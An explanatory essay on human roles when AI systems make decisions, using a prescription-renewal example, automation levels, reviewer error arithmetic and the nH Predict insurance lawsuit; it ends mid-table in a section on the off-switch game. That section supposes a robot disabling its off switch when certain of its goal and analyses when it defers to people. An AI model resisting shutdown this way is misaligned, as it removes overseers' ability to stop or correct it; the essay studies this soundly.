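# Human roles when AI systems make decisions, and what they mean for professional responsibility

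## What roles can a person have when an AI makes decisions?

A human in the loop is a person whose action is part of how an AI system's output takes effect, such as a doctor who signs a prescription drafted by software or an official who confirms a program's benefit decision. AI systems now make many decisions that doctors, lawyers, engineers and officials used to make. Their employers usually keep a person somewhere in the process, partly to catch mistakes and partly so that somebody answers for the result.

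The phrase "human in the loop" tells us little about what that person does. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how American and European law treats such people, deliberately defines the term to include someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do anything useful there. "Human control" also has no fixed meaning. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities that formed in January 2026 around AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. For people who ran agents on their own machines, control meant permissions, resource limits and a way to undo things, while for people discussing a social network where agents post, it had more to do with whether an agent's words deserved trust and who was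 answerable for them.

### One prescription, four arrangements

An invented case helps to clarify the terms. A man of 67 has taken ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, for six years and asks his clinic to renew it. His last kidney test, eleven months ago, was normal. Three weeks ago he began buying ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with ramipril can damage the kidneys, and the ibuprofen is not in his record. The clinic has an AI system that can read his record and a doctor who has known him for years.

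Under *decision support*, the AI advises and a person decides. The system notes that the kidney test is nearly due and suggests a renewal for three months. The doctor sees the suggestion and the full record, and she can phone the patient. She may renew, refuse, change the dose or ignore the advice, and her name goes on the prescription. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, call this the AI as adviser and report that it is the most widely used arrangement. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, points out that the physician still has to gather the findings and summarise them for the AI. If she never asks about painkillers, neither she nor the AI will know that the patient takes ibuprofen.

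In the *instrument role*, the person performs a fixed step, such as approving or signing, that requires little of her own judgement. For example, a system decides on prescription renewals overnight. In the morning, a doctor opens a list of sixty, each showing a name, a drug and a green mark, and presses a button to sign them all in her name. She sees the system's conclusions, but not the evidence for them unless she opens each file. She can strike out a renewal but can't change a dose on the screen.

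In the *context role*, the AI decides, and the person supplies facts, aims or constraints that it cannot obtain otherwise. Before renewing the prescription, the system asks the patient whether he has started any other medicine, including any he bought without a prescription. It could also ask the doctor or a pharmacist. The patient mentions the ibuprofen, and the system holds the renewal and orders a kidney test. His answer changed the outcome, but he didn't decide anything, and he may never see what the system did with his answer. It is an open question whose name belongs on the prescription. It could be a doctor who never looked at the case, the clinic, or the system's developer. This question matters in practice because Utah has run pilots in which an AI prescribes.

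In the *partner role*, the person and the AI both contribute judgement and can change each other's view, and a rule determines who settles disagreements. The system proposes renewing the prescription unchanged. The doctor objects that the man has been limping and is probably taking something for it. She phones him and learns that he is taking ibuprofen. With that added, the system recommends stopping the ibuprofen and keeping the ramipril, because the record shows how high his blood pressure was without it. The doctor had been about to suspend the ramipril, but now agrees to keep it for one month only, with a kidney test this week. Both have had the whole record and each other's reasons. The clinic's rule gives her the last word, so her name goes on the prescription. Other rules are possible, and Li and colleagues mention joint decisions in which the more confident party's answer is adopted.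 Without a rule, calling the two partners does not determine who decides when they disagree.

As a rough test, a person is in the instrument role if replacing them with another competent person, who knows different things about the patient, could not change the prescription. In the other three arrangements, the replacement could easily change it.

### The control loop behind the phrase

The "loop" comes from engineering. A gunner, for example, looks at where the gun points, compares that with the target, turns a handle and looks again. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history by an engineer who shaped the field, traces the idea to Tustin's 1944 work, which described the human operator with the same kinds of equations as the machine. By 1965, McRuer and colleagues had found that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together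 behave in much the same way each time. Engineers therefore had to model the operator and the machine as a pair.

Computers then took over the routine steering, and the operator began supervising them, a role Sheridan named supervisory control. The supervisor states goals and constraints, typically as if-then rules, and the machine carries them out using its own sensors. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A clinic that writes the rule "renew for three months if the kidney test is under a year old, otherwise ask" is supervising in this sense, even if nobody reviews individual renewals.

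In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Sheridan's history gives a shorter scale, which for the prescription would run like this:

1. The doctor does everything.
2. The computer proposes a renewal and carries it out if she approves.
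3. It carries out the renewal at a set time unless she objects.
4. It renews and always tells her.
5. It renews and tells her if it decides that she should know.
6. It renews and ignores her.

If a person is too busy to read the message, the renewal does not go through at step 2 but does at step 3, although the two steps look alike.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which one number on a scale cannot express. For the prescription, the stages are fetching the record, estimating the risk, choosing to renew, and sending the order to the pharmacy. Decision support automates much of the first two stages and leaves the choice to the doctor. The overnight list also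 automates the choice, so she only has to click before the order goes out. The context role exists because the first stage is incomplete. The software can choose whether to renew, but it has no way of finding out about the knee.

People used the single scale anyway. A critique on the STS Roundtable site quotes Sheridan expressing surprise in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions so seriously. It objects that a one-dimensional scale can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the scale's inventors never intended it as design guidance.

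### In, on and out of the loop

Another vocabulary describes people as in, on or out of the loop. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, explains it with everyday machines. A driver shifting gears in city traffic is in the loop because she controls the car directly. Someone who sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed is out of the loop. A person on the loop supervises the automation and steps in if it fails. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, considers this the tricky position. Someone supervising the coffee maker overnight would need a display of its current state, and would have to know the sequence of states well enough to notice if one did not occur. Airliners have such displays, but crews still miss things. Barshi thinks Korean Air Lines flight 007 was probably lost in 1983 partly because the pilots did not notice that the aircraft had stayed in the wrong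 navigation mode.

Sources define these terms differently. The European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines, as summarized in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describe a human in the loop as a person who can intervene in every decision cycle, and acknowledge that this is often neither possible nor desirable. They also use "human in command" for people who determine at a high level what the system does. Crootof and colleagues count many people whom others place on the loop as in the loop. The doctor with sixty lines to sign is fully in the loop by the Commission's wording, since she can intervene in each line, but at best on the loop by Barshi's, since she controls nothing directly.

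Position, then, does not settle influence. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to measure influence, borrowed from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points passes a question to an outside source, the oracle, and carries on with the answer. Here the oracle is the person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and pressing the stop button does not count as an answer. That gives three set-ups, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner:

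- *Trivial monitoring*: the program asks no real questions. It shows one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it.
- *Endpoint action*: the program asks exactly one real question, and the answer is the output. It shows the fastest route, the most economical and the most reliable, and the driver picks.
- *Involved interaction*: the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, the program asks when and with whom, and it may end by suggesting the train.

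Mathematically, a program under trivial monitoring computes a function that does not depend on the person. A program that queries the person only once, at the end, corresponds to a many-one reduction, and one that can query the person repeatedly corresponds to a Turing reduction. Both are standard ways of solving one problem using answers to another. With the same person, a program can solve more problems if it can make repeated queries, but each further query adds branches and makes the outcome harder to predict.

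The doctor with the overnight list is doing trivial monitoring. She can stop a renewal, which may matter a great deal to the patient, but she adds nothing to its content. Because the measure counts questions, it cannot distinguish the context role, in which a person passes on facts, from the partner role, in which a person contributes judgement. For example, a patient answering five questions about his medicines and a doctor arguing five points of treatment both count as involved interaction.

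### Whose instrument?

Either the AI or the doctor can be the other's instrument. In decision support, the doctor uses the AI as an instrument, like a stethoscope. With the overnight list, the doctor is the system's instrument because she passes its decisions to the pharmacy.

An arrangement can shift from one to the other while its label stays the same. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reads coded data about a patient with diabetes and recommends starting insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation, or set it aside and decide much as she would have without it. Lawton and colleagues fear that she will end up as a "sense-check on, or conduit for, the machine", under pressure from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.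 There is also a commercial reason to position a product as clinical support, since it reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one positioned as diagnostic. The label "decision support" is therefore weak evidence of what a product's user does in practice.

Their alternatives change what the system outputs. It could predict the likely blood results and risk of a heart attack for each treatment but recommend nothing, leaving the clinician and patient to discuss the options. A more advanced system could come close to the partner role by joining that conversation, drawing out the patient's worries about insulin and explaining its view as a colleague would.

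### Why the roles do not form a ladder

The partner role is not always better than the instrument role. When a routine renewal comes with recent tests and there is nothing new to report, a long exchange with the machine wastes the doctor's time. The man with the sore knee decided nothing, but he supplied the one fact that mattered. Crootof and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a physician who knows this can correct the system without having better medical judgement than it does.

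One job can mix all the roles. In a single morning, the same doctor may sign the overnight list, answer the system's question about a patient's living conditions, and work through a hard case with it. The task doesn't dictate the role either. Li and colleagues gave 270 people the same kind of income-prediction problems and assigned them to an AI that advised, one that acted as a peer, or one that decided under their supervision.

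Crootof and colleagues list nine roles of their own, but these are reasons for wanting a person there at all. The person may:

- correct errors
- act as a backstop when the system fails
- give reasons for decisions
- protect the dignity of those affected
- take the blame
- stand as proof that something has been done
- slow things down
- keep a job in existence
- link the system to its users

A person can have several roles at once, and some have nothing to do with accuracy. A signature alone gives an employer somebody to blame, but an employer who wants errors corrected has to give the signer evidence and time. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, warns against dividing work so that people are left with only marginal tasks, and argues for keeping the whole organisation in the loop, because colleagues and managers decide how anyone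 may use the output.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose that the overnight list goes out signed, the man keeps taking ibuprofen, and he ends up in hospital with kidney damage. The question "Who is responsible?" then has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Including accountability, in the everyday sense of having to explain oneself, there are five meanings.

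| Kind | What it means | For the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | Being one of the causes, not necessarily the main one | The system's decision, the doctor's signature and the ibuprofen all contributed |
| Moral responsibility | Having caused the harm, with a real choice and the means to foresee it | Doubtful for a doctor with sixty lines and no sight of the evidence |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences | The doctor must tell the patient why she signed, even if her reasons are poor |
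| Liability | The legal duty to compensate for harm or to accept a penalty | A court may order the doctor or the clinic to pay |
| Professional duty | What the role requires, before anything has gone wrong | The doctor must satisfy herself that a renewal is safe before she signs it |

Porter and colleagues use a test of causation from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Under this test, the signature and the clinic's choice of a screen with no question about other medicines are both causes, but that does not make anyone blameworthy. Moral responsibility also requires control and foresight, and blame requires a failure to meet some standard of care. Negligence, the usual route to compensation in common-law countries, requires a legal duty, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty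 was meant to prevent. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can also be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

Professional duty is the only one of the five that applies even when nothing goes wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that whoever assigns such a duty should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the person can carry it out, and keep it from conflicting with the person's other duties. A clinic that gives someone ten minutes to check sixty renewals fails the last two requirements, because that person cannot check them all and the duty to finish the list conflicts with the duty to check it.

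Most of the table does not apply to the software. It can cause an outcome and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot have duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. When an AI system decides on a renewal and the patient only answers its questions, some person or institution must still have the duty to make sure the renewal is safe, and the clinic has to decide which one before the system starts work.

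## Can a person who only approves an AI's decisions catch its errors?

A reviewer can catch some errors, but she can also create new ones by overturning correct decisions. If the doctor who signs sixty overnight renewals approves them all without looking, her patients are no safer than they would be without her review, but if she rejects renewals on a hunch, some patients will lose a drug they need.

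A reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose an AI system makes 500 decisions and gets 5 wrong. A reviewer checks all 500 and catches 3 of the errors, but she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 495 correct decisions, which is about 10. There are now about 12 errors instead of 5, because she missed 2 and added about 10.

More generally, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

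*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, *e* is 1% and *c* is 60%, so *f* has to be below about 0.6%, or three correct decisions out of 495, for her review to reduce errors. The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If it got 50 of the 500 wrong, she would catch 30, miss 20 and wrongly overturn 9, leaving 29 errors instead of 50. She breaks even when the system makes about 16 errors in 500. As the system improves, she has to wrongly overturn a smaller share of its correct decisions to avoid adding more errors than she removes.

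This counts all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. A missed drug interaction may kill someone, while a needless refusal may take a phone call to fix. In the example, the review is still worthwhile if the errors she catches are more than about three times as harmful as the ones she adds. It also helps if the decisions she strikes out go to a colleague instead of being reversed. The colleague then has 13 cases to check instead of 500, and may restore most of the ten correct decisions she struck out.

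### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is the automation bias that Lawton and colleagues feared in clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

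Training may not protect people either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For one group, the researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice on three of six cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the second group rather than bad advice harming the first.

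Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, which is the error rate in the example above, they missed 30%, partly because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Judging a benefit claim differs from searching an image, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 good decisions in a row has a similar reason to speed up.

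A person may also have too many decisions to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people, from computer science and psychology, 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they checked selectively, such as by working out where the AI was likely to award points unjustly or by concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and mainly recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

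Outside the laboratory, reviewers may have far less time. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months through a partly automated process, according to a ProPublica investigation cited in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for anyone to read a patient's file, whatever their training. Cigna is contesting the case.

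### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers cannot automate everything, so they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hardest ones. They also ask operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

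Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both jobs. Wartime research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The traditional remedy was to make operators write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A doctor's signature on each renewal may have the same weakness, because she can sign each line on the list without considering it.

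An employer often installs a machine because it decides better or faster than the person did, and then asks that person to check it. If she can't keep up with its reasoning, she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if her judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should override the machine. One answer is that she may have information the machine lacks, such as the ibuprofen in the renewal case. But she can't use it if the screen shows only a name, a drug and a green mark.

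The ability to take over from a machine also fades without practice. An operator who has spent years watching a reliable machine may be out of practice when it fails, and conditions are likely to be unusual then and require more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

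### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

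Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's highlighting become less attentive without it.

Critics doubt that three months is long enough to lose a skill that takes years to build. The study was also observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and that tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. In the later period, doctors who used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients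 could explain that drop more easily than lost skill could.

So the study is a reason to worry about loss of skill, but weak evidence of how large the loss is. It also measured how well doctors search by themselves, not how well they check an AI. The two are connected, though, because a doctor who no longer looks for adenomas herself has nothing to compare the AI's findings with.

### The nH Predict case

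Reviewers in the experiments were free to disagree with the machine, but at work their employer may discourage it. The best-documented example involves nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020.

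Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff to work out how naviHealth used the program. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and the program compares them with records of six million earlier patients. The case manager then recommends either more care or an end to payment, and a physician makes the final decision, so on paper two qualified people judge each case before the program's estimate affects the patient.

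According to the documents, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the program's estimates in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients allotted a total of 100 days could stay 101 days between them. Former case managers said missing the target exposed them to discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and paperwork deadlines. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and up to 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process them all properly.

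The physicians had the authority that the case managers lacked, but they may not have had the information. In 2021, staff complained that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." If that is right, this physician was making decisions without always knowing what the staff knew about the patients. Several former employees thought the program was useful but objected to managers turning its estimate into a deadline.

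The company rejects this account. It told STAT that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria, and that the program only helps staff, families and care providers to plan. It described the 1% target as one of several measures drawn from company-wide data, and said managers did not apply it to individual patients. It also said it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. After a court ruling in 2026, Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, repeated in Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that qualified physicians determine medical necessity, "not AI." The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but it is harder to establish how much it changed individual decisions, because the evidence for that comes largely from former employees, most of them anonymous.

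Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, making the now widely repeated claim that the program has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

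The newsletter, which campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, cites federal findings that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 97% of appealed denials of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed. If physicians made those denials, as the company maintains, then physicians approved many decisions that the insurers reversed on appeal.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide claims, and the remaining question is whether the company followed them. In a joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the companies forced nurses and physicians to follow the program's output exactly. The companies reply that the evidence will show that physicians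 made the decisions. The case may depend on how much a physician has to do before a court will consider the decision hers.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The company may withhold the source code and data. The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She deferred the question of whether the program decides coverage.

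That question was still open in September 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their experts, and the latest major filing that Georgetown Law lists is another scheduling order, dated 18 September. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Humana's *Answer to the Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that the company used the program in place of doctors.

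### Does oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

UnitedHealth's defence depends on physicians having been involved in the process. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, had warned about this kind of reliance on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask, and by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise systems that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Officials can answer any doubt about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. That person may then take the blame for the algorithm's failures, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

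Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would review that case before the system went into use. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the people who oversee algorithms.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, think that oversight can work if it is designed well. They agree with critics that overseers miss errors and add their own, that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that bad oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they treat these mostly as faults in particular arrangements, which an organisation can fix by changing its staffing, screens and performance targets, and by choosing overseers who know the subject.

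The disagreement is partly about which causes of failure an organisation can remove. It can give reviewers more time and abolish a target like naviHealth's. It probably can't make people good at watching for rare events, although it can stop relying on them for that. Automation bias is somewhere in between, since the more experienced radiologists showed less of it but still failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

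For now, Green has the stronger argument about proof. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for planning oversight in four areas, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. That is useful to know before a system goes live, but it doesn't show that oversight planned this way makes harm less likely and less severe, which is the standard in their own definition of oversight.

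### When approval does help

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. For the doctor with the overnight list, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Information is available.** She can see the kidney test and the list of medicines, and the screen tells her if nobody has asked about painkillers.
- **She can detect it.** The three doubtful renewals stand out from the fifty-seven routine ones, and she has time to read them.
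- **She can interpret it.** She knows what the combination of drugs does, and she finds out later whether her past decisions were right.
- **She is able to act.** She has the authority and the skill to change a dose as well as to refuse it, and is willing to do so.
- **Acting is feasible.** A change takes a minute or two and does not leave her with an unfinished list at noon.

Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct and the right intentions. A tired reviewer, for example, lacks self-control. A better screen can help with most of these conditions, but it can't make an overseer willing to act. A case manager may know exactly how long a patient needs to stay, but she has a strong reason not to recommend a longer stay if doing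 so risks her job.

Independence from the first decision seems to matter too. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and whose doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly after that. The company upheld the denial on appeal, and so did an outside body. A judge then ordered the insurer to pay in full. The judge had no target to meet and had heard from her family and the nursing home, who had seen the patient. But appeals are a poor substitute for a sound first review, because the ruling came more than three months after the denial, and by then Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

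Some errors are easier to see across many cases than in one. Gaube and colleagues recommend having people who watch how a system performs over days or weeks, as well as people who check single outputs. At naviHealth, a physician reviewing one patient on intravenous antibiotics might have thought the denial defensible. Staff in at least two states became alarmed when they noticed similar denials happening repeatedly. Someone with the power to change the system could have looked for that pattern deliberately.

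An organisation can also test its reviewers. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners something to find and measures how often they find it. A clinic could similarly add a few renewals known to be unsafe to each morning's list, count how many the doctor catches, and remove them all before anything reaches the pharmacy. It would also need a colleague to check a sample of her refusals to learn how often she rejects a safe renewal. With those two rates and an estimate of how often the system is wrong, the clinic could work out whether her review removes more errors than it adds.

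## Why would an AI that decides well still need people's knowledge?

An AI system can reason correctly from its records and still make the wrong decision if they leave out something important. Even a much more capable system would probably have renewed the ramipril unchanged if nobody had mentioned the ibuprofen. A person who knows something the system doesn't can therefore supply useful context without having better judgement than the system.

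### What people may know

Useful context comes in several kinds:

- **Facts that nobody recorded.** The ibuprofen is one. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example from emergency care. An algorithm predicts from health data what resources a patient will need, but the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more.
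- **Recent changes.** Criminal investigators at a British agency told Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, that offenders' behaviour and government guidance keep changing, and that a system would need people's help to keep up.
- **Unwritten rules.** A clinic's booking system may show no blood tests for two weeks, while the receptionist knows that the nurse will fit in an urgent one if a doctor phones.
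- **What the affected person wants.** The man may care more about walking without pain than about a small risk to his kidneys, or the reverse.
- **Which trade-offs are acceptable.** A child-protection agency has to decide how many families it will put through an intrusive investigation to find one child in danger.

Better records could supply the unrecorded facts, and eventually the recent changes and many of the unwritten rules, but not the trade-offs, because someone has to set those. Schrills and Franke make a similar distinction using a technician who controls an industrial oven. The technician needs to know how hot the oven is and also needs a target temperature, but a better thermometer helps only with the first. The patient's preference is partly a fact the clinic can record and partly a choice he makes and may change.

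### When is a question worth asking?

Asking takes up people's time, so a system shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer changes the decision, *L* is the average loss avoided when it does, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose 2 in 100 patients renewing ramipril take an unrecorded painkiller that should change the prescription, and finding out prevents $500 of harm on average. Asking about painkillers is then worth 0.02 × $500, or $10 per patient. If asking by text message costs $1 of people's time, the clinic should text everyone. A phone call from the doctor might cost $30, so it is only worthwhile for patients whose chance of taking such a painkiller is above 6%, perhaps because they recently came in about joint pain.

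If only half of the patients who take painkillers mention them when asked, the question is worth $5, which still justifies the message. If access to pharmacy sales data lowered *p* to 0.1%, the question would be worth 50 cents and the clinic should stop asking. A question that cannot change the decision, such as which knee hurts, is worth nothing.

Estimating *p* is the hard part. A system trained on records that never mention over-the-counter painkillers has no data on how often they matter, and may not ask about them. Someone who knows the work may first have to tell the system's designers what the records leave out.

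### The off-switch game

Sometimes an AI asks only whether it may go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI has a reason to ask this and accept a refusal, in order to find out whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so if it is certain of its goal, it may have a reason to disable the switch.

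In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure how good the action would be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the action's value, while the person knows the value itself.

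Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts alone, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it defers to a person who always knows, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 6 is the value of asking under the earlier rule, because her answer has a 0.3 probability of changing the decision and avoiding a loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

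Real people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, for good and bad actions alike, deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Asking her is better for the robot than acting alone only while her error rate *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The threshold is that high because the robot's own guess is so poor.

A better-informed robot should defer only to a person who makes far fewer mistakes. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting alone yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A more accurate system also left the doctor reviewing renewals less room for error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor,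 so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Their own model of human error is more favorable to deferring than a fixed rate, because the person errs less often when more is at stake. If she wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but lets the bad one through only 2% of the time, deferring in the first example yields about 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Making an AI so unsure of itself that it always defers would therefore make it less useful. Too little doubt is also a problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines a version in which a person signals her preferences and the robot estimates what she wants. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain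 about that estimate.

### What if the person doesn't know either?

The proof assumes that the robot and the person have the same goal, that asking her doesn't lower the payoff, that they interact only once and that she knows what the action is worth. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If asking lowers the payoff by 2 in the first example, she has to be wrong less than about 31% of the time instead of 46%. The shared goal matters more, because an AI built to reduce an insurer's spending would have no such reason to defer to a patient.

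Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In their main example, she wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code to do it. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. The AI can tell which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

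| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

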